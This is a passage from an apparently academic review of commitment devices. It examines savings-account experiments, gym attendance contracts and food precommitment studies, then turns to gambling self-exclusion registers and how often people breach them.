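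To open either account, a saver signed up during the marketer's visit and paid her opening deposit a week later. This delay worked much like the ratification rule that Schelling considered. Of the 159 people who signed up for the installment account, 45 never paid. Some may have changed their minds, while others may not have had the cash, since 150 pesos was about a day's wage.

That left 114 installment savers, or 27% of those who got the offer. Of those offered the locked account, 42% accepted. By the time people reached their goal dates, after about 130 days on average, the installment offer had raised savings by 429 pesos and the locked-account offer by 148. For the people who accepted, the estimated increases were 1,392 and 303 pesos. The locked-account offer raised savings by 33 pesos a month, almost the same as SEED's 34, which makes the earlier result more credible.

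Of the 114 installment savers, 63 (55%) defaulted, even though the averages look good. Of those 63, 35 made no deposit after the first, and 31 lost everything they had put in. The locked account had no penalty, but 79% of the people who opened one never deposited again. Those among them who had set a goal amount couldn't get their opening deposit back.

The share of people who accept a device is therefore a poor guide to how many will carry out the plan behind it:

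| Experiment | What people agreed to | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | No withdrawals before a goal date or amount | 28% | 50% deposited again after opening |
| Giné and colleagues | Loss of deposits after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 35% passed at six months |
| Kaur and colleagues | Half pay for missing a work target | 36% | 97% met the target |
| Schilbach | Pay that depended on a test for alcohol | 49% if free, 32% at a cost | 63% passed |
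| John, installment account | Regular deposits, with a penalty for default | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| John, locked account | No withdrawals before a goal date or amount | 42% | 21% deposited again after opening |

John explains the defaults mainly by partial naivety about present bias. In a simplified version of her model, a deposit costs the saver c today and is worth g to her later. She makes it only if the penalty for skipping it is at least

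D = c − βg

Suppose a deposit costs a saver 100 pesos now (c) and brings a later benefit worth 150 (g), which she values at only half that when the deposit is due (β = 0.5). She needs a penalty of at least 25 pesos for skipping the deposit to make sure she makes it. If she expects her β to be 0.6, she thinks a penalty of 10 will be enough, so she signs up for 10, skips the deposit and loses the 10 pesos.

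She could avoid this by choosing a penalty well above what she thinks she needs. But illness or lost income might force her to default however determined she was, and a large penalty would then cost her more. In the model she therefore chooses the smallest penalty that she expects to work, and even a tiny error is enough to make her default. If she expected her β to be 0.51, she would choose a penalty of 23.5 and still default. Someone who knows she is badly tempted may realize that only a large penalty would work, decide that it's too risky and not sign at all. Carrera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalty contracts.

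About 80% of installment savers chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. 31% of savers stopped right after the opening deposit, while a later survey suggested that emergencies hit about 3% of people in a given week. This counts against simple bad luck as the explanation, because bad luck should have caused defaults at about the same rate throughout.

John also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. She tested for present bias with choices between earlier and later payments, some of them real. She then asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years. They said how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported more temptation signed up less often, but chose larger penalties when they did.

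This evidence is weaker for the defaulters as a whole, because only 22% of them showed present bias on the test, hardly more than the 17% in the full sample. John thinks the test missed many cases, since over a third of people always took the earlier payment and so could never show a reversal. That may be right, but most defaulters still showed no direct sign of the bias that is supposed to explain their behavior. Other things probably contributed to the defaults. Among installment savers, women with less say over household decisions defaulted more often, perhaps because they had expected to set aside money each week but their families objected. People who had an emergency during the savings period also seem to have defaulted more often.

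So a default doesn't show that a saver had stopped wanting to save. It could mean that her penalty was too small, that her husband objected or that her child got sick. Her reaction to a second offer is more informative. After all the goal dates had passed, the installment savers could order the same account again. Ordering was free but required a new plan and a good deal of paperwork. About 65% of those who had completed their plans ordered the account again, as did 29% of those who had defaulted.

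The refusals are hard to interpret. A woman who had already paid for her roof might not need another account, and one who had defaulted might still want to save but have learned that this contract didn't make her do it. The defaulters who asked for another contract had already lost money under one, so they at least still wanted to be bound after a bad experience. The gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues tests more directly how many people sign such contracts by mistake.

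Whether the offer did more good than harm depends on how one weighs the people who succeeded against those who defaulted. It raised the share of people who bought what they were saving for without borrowing by 8 percentage points. John calculates that the 51 who succeeded could have covered the penalties of the 63 who defaulted by paying 223 pesos each, about 8% of the average goal. No one did, and signing up was probably a mistake for the 31 who lost their whole balance.

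### Keeping money from relatives

People may also lock up money to keep it from somebody else. A woman with cash at home may have to refuse a husband who wants to spend it or a cousin who needs a loan, and she can avoid this if the money is in a bank that won't release it. Bryan and colleagues exclude such arrangements from their definition of a commitment device but say there is strong evidence of demand for them in developing countries.

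SEED could have served either purpose. Only the account holder could withdraw the money. The marketers reported that some husbands tried to influence the choice of goal, and in those cases the marketers asked only for the wife's goal. In *Female Empowerment*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010) found that after a year the offer had slightly increased married women's say in household decisions. The increase was equivalent to one woman in twenty gaining a larger role in one of nine kinds of decision, and it was twice as large among women who had started with less say than most. Households also shifted their spending toward durable goods that women mostly use. The researchers found no such changes when the offer went to a man.

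This shows that the account gave some wives more power, but they may not have opened it for that reason. A woman who only wanted to control her own spending would also have ended up with savings that her husband couldn't touch. Other facts suggest that keeping money from husbands wasn't the main motive. Single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open an account, and an earlier survey in the region had found that wives held the money in 84% of households. But single women in the Philippines often live with their extended families, so they may have wanted to protect their savings from parents or siblings.

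John's trial separates the motives better, because her two accounts suited different needs. The locked account protected savings from relatives because nobody could withdraw the money early, but it did nothing to make people save. The installment account pushed people to save, but they could withdraw the money at any time by accepting the penalty, so relatives could press them to do so. People who faced heavy requests for money from family, friends and neighbors were about 12 percentage points more likely than others to take the locked account, but no more likely to take the installment account. Present bias and reported temptation didn't predict who took the locked account. Only 219 people were offered that account, and the result for requests is marginally significant, so it needs confirming. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that the 42% who accepted it wanted protection from themselves.

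The motive also matters when someone asks for her money back early. Her later self may have given in to temptation, as in the usual account of self-control, or her husband may want the money. One SEED customer told interviewers that she and her husband always fought about not being able to withdraw the money in an emergency. If she had asked the bank for it, she might have been passing on his wishes without changing her own.

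## Experiments on whether signing up reflects a real wish to be bound

The savers and smokers in these trials were responding to an offer from a bank employee. Some may have accepted because they wanted to be bound, but others may have misjudged the terms, disliked refusing, or assumed that a bank wouldn't offer something useless. Take-up figures include all of these people. Researchers have tried to tell them apart in other experiments, the most thorough of which took place at a gym.

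### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a fitness center in a large Midwestern city. Members filled in an online questionnaire, and the center then recorded their visits for four weeks. The questionnaire included a choice between a certain $80 and $80 paid only if they came at least 12 times in those weeks. The conditional $80 can never pay more than the certain $80, so economists usually conclude that anyone who chooses it wants to make herself go.

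With a target of 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. In the last of the study's three rounds, the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to randomly chosen members, whether or not they had wanted it. The contract added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and about 4 for those who hadn't, so wanting the contract did not predict a larger response to it. About 35% of the people who took it up missed the target.

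Researchers often treat results like these as proof that people know about their self-control problems. But Carrera and colleagues also offered the same members the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came 11 times or fewer, with matching versions for the other two targets. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional offer. Members who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the other kind, and nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold. A few members may have been exercising too much and wanted to cut down, but that can't explain why someone would accept both, since nobody can sensibly want to force herself to go at least 12 times and also at most 11.

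Carelessness explains little of this. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed that or a similar check lowered take-up of the contracts for fewer visits only from 31% to 30%. Members also hadn't misread "fewer" as "more," because those who expected to come often thought they would probably meet a contract for more visits and probably break one for fewer. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or even four visits accepted the contracts for fewer visits nearly as often as everyone else, so these contracts weren't popular only with people who rarely came.

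Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Even if such errors are rare and go in both directions, they can inflate take-up a great deal. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option. Among 1,000 people, the choices would look like this:

| | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who want the contract | 45 | 5 |
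| 950 people who don't | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 140 | 860 |

Take-up is 14%, almost three times the share of people who want the contract, and only about a third of those who accept it want it. The errors don't cancel out because the people who don't want the contract, and so can err only by accepting it, far outnumber those who do.

The overlap between the two kinds of contract suggests that some people make mistakes much more often than others. If nobody wanted either contract, and half the members always declined while the other half picked at random, a quarter of all members would accept any given contract, and half of those who accepted one would also accept its opposite. The figures for the contracts for fewer visits are close to that pattern. Take-up of the contracts for more visits was higher, but members expected to come 11.5 times on average without any payment, so a target of 8 must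 have looked almost risk-free to many of them.

This design can't separate errors from politeness. Someone who likes to say yes, feels she ought to, or trusts researchers to offer only good things would also accept both contracts. There is some evidence that an audience affects people's commitments. *Self-Control, Commitment and Peer Pressure* (Bonein and Denant-Boemont, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could commit themselves to a level of performance on a task while a more entertaining activity tempted them. They made firmer commitments when their peers would later learn of their decisions. Few researchers have looked for such influences. Of the 33 studies of take-up that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, 17 mentioned pressure, confusion or a similar alternative explanation, and only 8 discussed one in depth.

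### Measuring the wish to change

Carrera and colleagues also measured how much members wanted to change their behavior, using a method less sensitive to errors. Members considered payments of $1 to $12 per visit. For each rate, they estimated how often they would come and stated the largest guaranteed sum they would give up to be paid that rate.

Suppose a member expects to come 8 times and the rate goes up by 10 cents. If she has no self-control problem, the raise is worth the 80 cents it will earn her. If she would give up more than that, she probably values the raise because it will get her to the gym more often. The researchers call the excess the behavior change premium. For a raise of Δ dollars from a rate of p, it is

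premium = [w(p + Δ) − w(p)] / Δ − [a(p) + a(p + Δ)] / 2

Here w(p) is the most she would give up for a payment of p per visit, and a(p) is the number of visits she expects to make at that rate. The first term is what she would pay for each dollar of the raise, and the second is what she will earn from each dollar if her forecast is right.

Members expected to make 11.5 visits without payment and 12.9 at $1 per visit, so the first dollar should have been worth about $12.20 to them. They would have given up $18.30 for it on average, a premium of about $6. Some of that premium may reflect an urge to accept any incentive, so the researchers prefer the average premium across the later raises, which was $1.20 for each extra dollar per visit. Members expected each extra dollar to lead to 0.67 more visits, so they were willing to pay about $1.78 for each additional visit.

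Errors mostly cancel out in this average because members are as likely to bid too little as too much, but the measure is unreliable for a single member. About a third of individual premiums were negative, and the researchers attribute most of these to mistakes rather than a wish to exercise less.

So members as a group wanted to exercise more than they expected to, but those who wanted it most were only slightly more likely to accept the contracts. A member whose premium was one standard deviation above another's was only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract for more visits. Members who overestimated their attendance more were also more likely to accept. Even after excluding people who had accepted contradictory contracts, those who accepted only the contract for more visits did not have higher premiums.

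Before answering, a random half of the members received information about their own habits. In the first round this was a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, and it had no effect. In later rounds they also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and they read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This fuller version made their forecasts more realistic and made them more eager to change, raising their average premium by $1.36, from $0.66. But it also made them less willing to accept a contract for more visits, presumably because they could now see how likely they were to miss the target and lose $80.

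### What the contracts did for the people who took them

From the members' forecasts, bids and actual visits, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average present bias (β) of 0.55 and an average perceived present bias (β̃) of 0.84. They estimated that members valued the later benefit of a visit at $9.66. On the day itself, a member with these values counts that benefit as 0.55 × 9.66 = $5.31 and goes only if she would pay less than that to avoid the effort. In advance, she expects to go whenever she would pay less than 0.84 × 9.66 = $8.11 to avoid it, and she would like to go whenever she would pay less than the full $9.66, so she foresees roughly a third of her bias.

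People could overestimate their visits for reasons other than ignorance of present bias. In an experiment on procrastination, the economist Gibson examined how people responded to information about their past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistent choices but were compatible with simple optimism. Carrera and colleagues defend their reading by pointing out that the fuller information changed their estimate of β̃ but left their estimates of β and of the benefit almost unchanged. That would be an odd coincidence if they had mistaken another kind of error for ignorance of present bias.

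These estimates suggest that the contracts harmed the people who accepted them, on average. The researchers judged harm by the member's long-run view, in which β is 1. By that standard, accepting the contract cost a member the equivalent of $7.91 for a target of 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Most of the harm came from lost money. If 35% of those who accept the 12-visit contract miss the target, they forfeit 0.35 × $80 = $28 per person who signed, and the extra exercise made up for only part of that. A plain subsidy of $1.90 per visit, paid to everyone, would have raised average attendance by the same amount with more benefit for the effort involved, because it would have spread the extra visits more evenly across people and days.

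Carrera and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from these results. They studied one gym and one type of contract, and a different contract might do more good. Some savings and work experiments involved larger stakes, which may have led people to think harder, though the gym members were probably better with numbers than the participants in those experiments. The members were also risking the researchers' money, and take-up is usually lower when people have to risk their own, as it was among the smokers in the Philippines. The researchers accept that take-up may be some evidence of whether people know their own weaknesses, but they object to treating it as sufficient.

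### Whether the people who sign up are the ones with the problem

If people accept commitment devices because they know they will otherwise give in, those who give in most should be among the most eager to sign up, unless they are unaware of the problem. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, studied how people allocated work over time and whether they wanted to be bound to a plan. Their test identified 33% of participants as present-biased, but 59% accepted commitment, so at least 26% of participants accepted without having shown present bias. Present bias did predict demand for the device, but it explained only about 5% of the variation.

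The relationship was reversed in two grocery delivery programs. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, worked with stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, where 389 customers ordered food a week ahead from a list of 20 items. On delivery day, the driver surprised them with other foods from the list and let them make up to four exchanges. The customers didn't know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to please a researcher.

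In the first week, 46% of customers exchanged some of the food they had ordered, and their final selections had more calories and less fruit and vegetables than their orders. In later weeks they could give up the right to make exchanges, and 53% did so. Of the customers who had made exchanges in the first week, 44% gave up the right, compared with 60% of those who had kept their original orders. About six in ten of the people who bound themselves had therefore shown no sign of needing to, since they had exchanged nothing in the first week.

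The offer had no detectable effect on what people received. Sadoff and colleagues judged welfare by three standards: what customers chose in advance, what they chose at the door, and the foods they never exchanged, on which both choices agreed. By any of these standards, the offer made no difference to about 80% of customers. The third standard is useful because it doesn't assume that either the earlier or the later choice was better. By that standard, only half of the inconsistent customers were worse off for changing their orders, so the advance order was not always the better guide to what a customer wanted.

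Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, also found demand for commitment among people who already controlled themselves, in this case at a college canteen. Toussaert (2019) found a different pattern in a weight-loss program. When asked which lunches they wanted the program to reimburse, nearly half of the participants strictly preferred to exclude the foods they had rated most tempting and unhealthy. These people were more likely than others to sign a contract to meet a goal and less likely to meet it. Participants may have known their weaknesses better because they had already joined a program to lose weight. The question was also about foods that each participant had named as a problem, so choosing to exclude them was less likely to be a polite response to a novel offer.

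### People who expect to resist

Some of the grocery customers who bound themselves without needing to may have wanted to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, that effort can make temptation harmful even to a person who always resists it. Toussaert (2018) looked for such people in an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*.

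Toussaert gave 120 participants the dull task of watching a four-digit number that changed every second and entering, at five unpredictable moments, the last number they had seen. Each correct answer earned $2. Toussaert tempted them with gossip. Everyone had written down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant had picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter read it in front of the group and looked surprised. Participants could read the story during the task, but would then be paid for only four of the five answers.

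Participants ranked three options: doing the task with no access to the story, reading the story for certain, and deciding during the task. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, someone who expects to resist the story, but with effort, puts "no access" first, "decide later" second and "read the story" last. This was the most common ranking, chosen by 43 people (36%). If people had chosen at random among the 13 possible rankings, only about 8% would have picked it. Just 2.5% put "no access" first and ranked the other two equally, as the model of a person with present bias who knows she will give in predicts.

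The most common ranking could also come from someone who thinks there is some chance she will give in. Toussaert therefore asked participants what they planned to do. She also paid them for accurate guesses about the choice of another participant with the same ranking, because paying for predictions about themselves would have given them a reason to make those predictions come true. Nearly all of those with the most common ranking expected to resist. Whatever their ranking, a randomly chosen half of the participants then got the menu that let them decide later, so Toussaert could see how people who wanted the restriction behaved without it. Only one person with the most common ranking read the story, while more than 20% of the others did.

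These people understood the offer and were right about themselves. Participants did somewhat worse at the task when the story was available, which may have been because resisting took effort or because curiosity distracted them. The temptation was mild, and 25 of the 43 would pay some amount to lose access to the story rather than decide later. The average for all 43 was 14 cents. The experiment shows that people who expect to resist can still want a restriction, but not how common they are among people facing a year of betting or drinking.

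### Whether people would make the same choice again

A person may fully understand an offer and still choose differently the next day. Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, offered snacks to participants in a long-running study in Peru who were due for a blood test. Participants could commit to a snack a day ahead or choose one on the spot, and 68.5% wanted to commit. Explaining the purpose of precommitment to some of them did not significantly change demand for it.

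Some people committed themselves to an unhealthy snack, perhaps because they wanted a treat after the needle or just wanted the matter settled. Either way, it would be wrong to assume that they were binding themselves to be virtuous. The researchers then overrode the decisions of a randomly chosen group, so some people who had wanted to fix their snack in advance had to choose on the spot. Those who had picked a healthy snack chose healthy food less often than if their commitment had stood, and those who had picked an unhealthy one chose healthy food more often.

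Random changes of mind would produce the same opposite effects as temptation. When a commitment is binding, everyone who picked the healthy snack gets it, so letting them change their minds can only lower the healthy share in that group. Among people who picked the unhealthy snack, the share can only rise. The result still shows that commitments can lock in an unhealthy choice as well as a healthy one, and that some people would have chosen differently the next day.

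Researchers have to ask the same people more than once to find out whether the wish for commitment is stable. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, note that few studies have done so, although more than 50 have measured take-up, with results from 11% to 93%. They designed an experiment in which University of Oxford students and staff would compare seven versions of a meal-ordering website that offered different types of meal. Participants would rank the versions, put a price on them and choose between pairs, then do all of this again.

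In a pilot with 91 people, who answered only once, participants preferred the smaller menu in 28% of comparisons when they ranked the versions, 21% when they chose between pairs and 17% when they named prices. All three methods agreed on 48% of comparisons, against the 13% that random answers would produce, so the preferences were not just noise. But relying on one method would often have led to a conclusion that another method contradicted. The registry entry for the full experiment lists it as completed in November 2024, but Suchy and Toussaert have not posted results there, so their test can't yet show whether these preferences are stable.

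Indirect evidence suggests that the tendency to precommit is partly a trait. *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that people who often precommitted in a task that required effort also tended to do so in one that required waiting, with a correlation of about 0.35. A general habit of accepting offers could produce the same correlation, as it may have done with the opposing gym contracts. A wish to strengthen their motivation also explained participants' choices better than a fear that their willpower would fail, so even people who consistently use commitment devices may not think of themselves as weak-willed.

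### What makes a sign-up more credible

Asking people a second time helps if their mistakes are independent. In the example with 1,000 people, about 40 of the 50 who want the contract would accept it twice, as would about 10 of the 950 who don't. The share of genuine acceptances would rise from about a third to about four-fifths. But if the mistakes come mainly from people who accept almost anything, those people will accept again, and a second yes adds much less information. Letting people use the device between the two decisions should help more. Carrera and colleagues point out that in the data-entry experiment by Kaur and colleagues, workers' contract choices matched signs of time inconsistency only after repeated exposure to the contracts.

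Charging a price for commitment screens out casual acceptances better than requiring a stake does, because someone who is sure she will succeed expects to get her stake back. Toussaert reports that demand for commitment fell from 59% to almost nothing when Augenblick and colleagues charged $0.25 for it. Demand fell much less among Schilbach's participants in Chennai.

Small payments are still weak evidence. In Toussaert's experiment, 6 of the 19 people who had ranked their two best menus equally were then willing to pay to get one instead of the other. Errors also push up the average price people say they would pay when the lowest possible answer is zero, because people can overstate what a device is worth to them but can't say that they would pay to avoid it. And charging a price can screen out people who want to be bound, such as a gambler who badly wants exclusion but has lost her savings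 and can't pay for it.

Looking for a device without anyone suggesting it should also count as evidence that a person wants to be bound. She can't be accepting it out of politeness toward the person offering it, and the effort of finding it would deter some people who don't much want it. Sadoff and colleagues remark that demand for commitment seems lukewarm outside experiments. This could mean that offers produce much of the demand that researchers measure, or that most people who would benefit don't know it. Giving extra weight to an unprompted search is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared people who went looking for a device with people who accepted an offer. The search is therefore some evidence that the woman who looked up the exclusion register by herself one Sunday wanted to be bound, but she may have misread the terms, and something her husband said the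 day before may have prompted her to look.

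## Gambling self-exclusion: registers, surveys and breaches

By mid-2026, about 40,000 people in Australia and more than 600,000 in the UK were barred from licensed online gambling at their own request. Unlike most participants in the experiments, they barred themselves from something that was often costing them a lot of money, and many did so for years. But hardly any studies of self-exclusion have used a control group, and what the numbers mean depends heavily on how each register works.

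### How a register works

Australia launched its national register, BetStop, in August 2023. It covers every licensed online and telephone betting company but no betting shops, pubs or casinos. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes the process in detail.

To join, a person gives her name, date of birth, home address, email address and phone number. The company that runs the register confirms the email address and phone number, and checks the other details against an official document such as her driver's license. She chooses an exclusion period from three months to a lifetime. She can also name up to five support people, whom the company contacts if she extends her exclusion, tries to cancel it or is about to finish it.

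More than half of registrations have taken less than five minutes. The designers wanted people to be able to join as soon as they decided to, since many join in a crisis. Users told Eccles that they valued the speed, but it also lets someone exclude herself for life during one bad evening, without the week that John's savers had to reconsider.

Each betting company submits its customers' details, and software checks them against the register. If a customer's details match, the company must close her account, return her balance and stop sending her marketing. It can't take her bets or open a new account for her until her exclusion ends. The register does not send its list to the companies. Eccles thought that sharing it with close to 200 companies, many of them small, would endanger registrants' privacy.

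A match can fail because betting companies may identify customers with less information than the register requires. Some failures are accidental, as when one database has "John" and the other has "Jon," but others happen because an excluded person deliberately gives different details. Eccles cites a news report about an excluded person who lost more than A$70,000 after signing up to bet with a different first name, email address and phone number. Other excluded people bet through the account of a spouse or friend.

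Betting companies also break the rules. *Six wagering providers breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026), from the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), describes investigations of six companies. Their violations included letting registered people open accounts and bet, and sending them marketing. So an excluded person may bet after receiving an advertisement that the company should not have sent.

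Two weeks before an exclusion ends, the operator emails the registrant and encourages her to extend it. If she does nothing, she comes off the register and gets a second email inviting her to rejoin. Her old accounts stay closed, so she has to open a new one before she can bet.

She can also leave early, but only after three months. She must first talk it over with a counselor, psychologist or family doctor and sign a statutory declaration (a formal written statement) that she has done so. The operator then waits seven days and removes her unless she withdraws the request. Even people who chose a lifetime exclusion can leave this way, according to The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules*. BetStop's lifetime option is therefore a hard commitment for three months and a softer one after that. Anyone who has been on the register before can apply to leave at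 any time.

This is about to change, because Parliament has passed reforms that mostly take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026). The department's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026) explains that the draft published in May extended the three-month minimum to people who rejoin and required anyone who wants to leave early to confirm the request again after the seven days. The draft used repeated confirmation to prevent hasty release, whereas Schelling considered it as a way to keep people from binding themselves too quickly.

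Sweden's register, Spelpaus, is harder to leave. People exclude themselves for one, three, six or twelve months and can't cancel during that time. A twelve-month exclusion continues afterward until the person ends it. Spelpaus also covers more kinds of gambling than BetStop, including casinos and gambling machines.

### Who joins, and for how long

BetStop had 53,308 registrations by December 1, 2025, and 34,266 of them were active. By June 30, 2026, it had 65,430 registrations, of which 40,160 were active, according to ACMA's *BetStop* statistics. The Australian Government (2026) reported more than 67,000 registrations and more than 41,000 active exclusions that August. The UK's online gambling register is much larger. Gamstop (2026), which runs it, reported that 614,738 people were on it in July 2026.

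Most people on BetStop chose either a fairly short exclusion or the longest one available:

| Length of exclusion | Registrants by June 30, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11,784 | 18% |
| More than 3 months, up to 2 years | 24,800 | 38% |
| 2 to 5 years | 2,754 | 4% |
| More than 5 years | 937 | 1% |
| Lifetime | 25,155 | 38% |

Eccles reports that 70% of current users with a support person had chosen a lifetime exclusion, as had 56% of those without one. These shares are higher than 38% mainly because short exclusions expire and drop out of the count, while lifetime exclusions accumulate. Anyone who looked only at current users would overestimate how many people want to give up betting for good.

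The gap between 70% and 56% may exist because people who are more determined to stop are also more willing to tell somebody. People may also choose a longer exclusion when somebody they know will hear about it, as participants did in Bonein and Denant-Boemont's experiment on peer pressure. Only about one user in ten has named a support person. Of the people who knew about the option but hadn't used it, 45% told ACMA's researchers that their gambling was a private matter and 30% said they were too embarrassed to ask anyone.

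Far more people may want to exclude themselves than have done so. Only a third of Australians who had bet in the past year had heard of BetStop, so a gambler's absence from the register is very weak evidence of what she wants. Registrants most often learned about it from betting websites and apps (17%), which have to promote it, followed by news stories and word of mouth (16% each) and online searches (15%). Some of those who searched may have been looking, unprompted, for a way to stop, which none of the experiments could study.

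Gamblers who exclude themselves usually have a gambling problem, whereas many of the people who accepted commitment in several of the experiments had shown no sign of needing it. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, and 135 of them (9%) had used Spelpaus. On a standard questionnaire, 56% of these self-excluders scored as problem gamblers, compared with 9% of people who had never excluded themselves. Another 24% of the self-excluders were at moderate risk. Only 13% reported no problems, and exclusion may have helped some of them reach that point.

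### Why people join

People often cite money and family when they explain why they excluded themselves. Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, interviewed 15 people who had used Spelpaus. Some joined after winning a large sum and quickly gambling it away, and others after a family crisis, a conflict or a stretch of unemployment. Many had come to think that they gambled too much, though they disagreed about whether they had a real gambling problem. These accounts are consistent with a standing judgment against gambling, but a particular event often came just before the decision. A large loss may convince someone of a view she has been forming for years, or it may only upset her for a week.

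Two participants had motives that are much weaker evidence of a wish to be stopped. One woman excluded herself partly to help prevent a relative with a severe gambling problem from gambling through other people's accounts. She had gambling problems too, so the exclusion may also have served to restrain her. Another participant had been refused a debt settlement for not having completed a year of self-exclusion, and was thinking of applying again and expected to need the full year to qualify.

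Schelling worried about this kind of pressure. The debt applicant may also have wanted to stop gambling. But they would have had reason to request exclusion even if they didn't, so the request is weak evidence that they wanted to stop.

Pressure from family is harder to detect. Eccles says that friends and relatives are often the ones who suggest that a gambler get help. A suggestion may only tell her that the register exists, but if a relative threatens to leave, she may sign up against her own judgment. Some relatives register the gambler without asking. BetStop's operator has investigated cases in which somebody registered another person without their consent, although the law allows people to register only themselves.

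A person can be on an exclusion list without having asked to be. Under Switzerland's gambling law, casinos must also bar customers who appear to be addicted or to be betting more than they can afford. Anyone using an exclusion to infer what a customer wanted would first have to find out whether the customer asked for it.

### How many people gamble anyway

In the Swedish survey, 65 of the 133 self-excluders who answered the question (49%) had gambled during an exclusion. Because so few people answered, the confidence interval is wide, from about 40% to 57%. In a similar survey in 2020, the figure was 38%.

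This difference does not show that breaches are becoming more common. The 2020 survey covered people who had gambled online at least ten times in a year and included only about 70 self-excluders, so the difference could be due to chance. Both surveys also asked about any exclusion since Spelpaus opened in 2019, so people had more time by 2022 to exclude themselves and then gamble.

The 49% figure probably overstates the share of self-excluders who gamble during an exclusion, because the survey only included people who had gambled in the past year. Someone who joined Spelpaus in 2020 and never gambled again would not have been in the sample.

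The breaches reported in the survey also include some fairly minor ones. The question covered any gambling while excluded, but Spelpaus does not apply to lottery tickets from a grocery store or the low-stakes casino tables in some Swedish restaurants. A man who joined to get away from online slot machines and then bought a lottery ticket would count as having breached his exclusion, though he may have given up everything he meant to.

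Among those who named the kinds of gambling they had done, 82% mentioned online casinos, 47% sports betting, 43% lotteries and 24% restaurant casinos. The 82% was 40 people, so only about 49 of the 65 people seem to have given details. Depending on what the other 16 or so did, the share of all 65 who used online casinos is between 62% and 86%.

Even the lower figure points to a large gap in coverage. Spelpaus checks every login at a licensed online casino, so most of these 40 people must have used an unlicensed site, usually a foreign one, or another person's account. Most patients at a Swedish clinic for gambling disorder in 2021 had excluded themselves, and most of those had gambled during the exclusion. Foreign websites were by far the most common way to do so.

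It is less certain how many people use unlicensed sites while excluded. Tjernberg and colleagues describe the 38% and 49% as the shares who gambled with unlicensed operators, but the 2022 survey asked about gambling of any kind. They also cite a Swedish Gambling Authority survey that did cover unlicensed operators and found that 25% had used them while excluded. That is a better estimate of how many people bypass the register altogether. Six of the 15 people Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed had gambled with overseas companies during an exclusion.

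Offshore gambling companies are also a problem in Australia, where some people told Eccles that these companies had contacted them while they were on BetStop. The regulator has asked internet providers to block more than 1,600 illegal gambling sites since 2019 (Australian Department of Infrastructure, *Gambling Reforms 2026 Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Under the new law, banks will also be able to block payments to illegal operators (Australian Government, *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed*, 2026). This should help people who want to be stopped, because payments are harder to disguise than websites.

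Nobody knows how many people breach a BetStop exclusion. In the register's first two years, nearly 48,000 people joined and ACMA received 669 complaints about it, roughly half of them about excluded people being able to bet. ACMA and the betting industry both think that few people get around the register on purpose. But complaints are a poor way to count those who do, because a woman who has secretly opened an account in her sister's name has little reason to report it.

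### Whether exclusion reduces gambling

In a survey by the research company ORIMA for the regulator, 81% of the BetStop registrants who responded said they had completely stopped betting on sports and racing, and another 15% said they had cut down (ACMA, 2025). However, only 381 of the 12,876 people ORIMA invited took part, a response rate of 3% (SBC News, *ACMA hopeful self-exclusion figures will support BetStop review*, 2025). People who had stopped betting may have been much more willing to answer questions about it than people who were betting under another name.

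Even a survey that everyone answered would overstate the effect if it only compared people before and after they joined. Gamblers tend to exclude themselves when their gambling is at its worst, and the next few months would usually have been better anyway. Suppose a woman loses $300 in an ordinary month and $1,500 in a bad one, and one month in six is bad, so she loses $500 a month on average. If she joins after a bad month, she can expect to lose $500 the next month even if the register does nothing. If she then loses $350, a before-and-after comparison would put the register's saving at $1,150, when the real figure is more like $150.

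Other things also change when people join a register. In the ORIMA survey, 53% of registrants were getting other support, such as counseling or help from family. Someone who has just decided to quit might also delete her betting apps and give her husband the bank cards. Her decision to quit might have led her to gamble less even without a register.

In the longest follow-up, *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most were gambling less and had fewer gambling problems, yet half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded at least once. Nelson and colleagues concluded that people had benefited more from enrolling than from enforcement. If so, many of them enrolled as part of a serious attempt to quit. But here too, people who were doing well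 may have been easier to find and more willing to talk.

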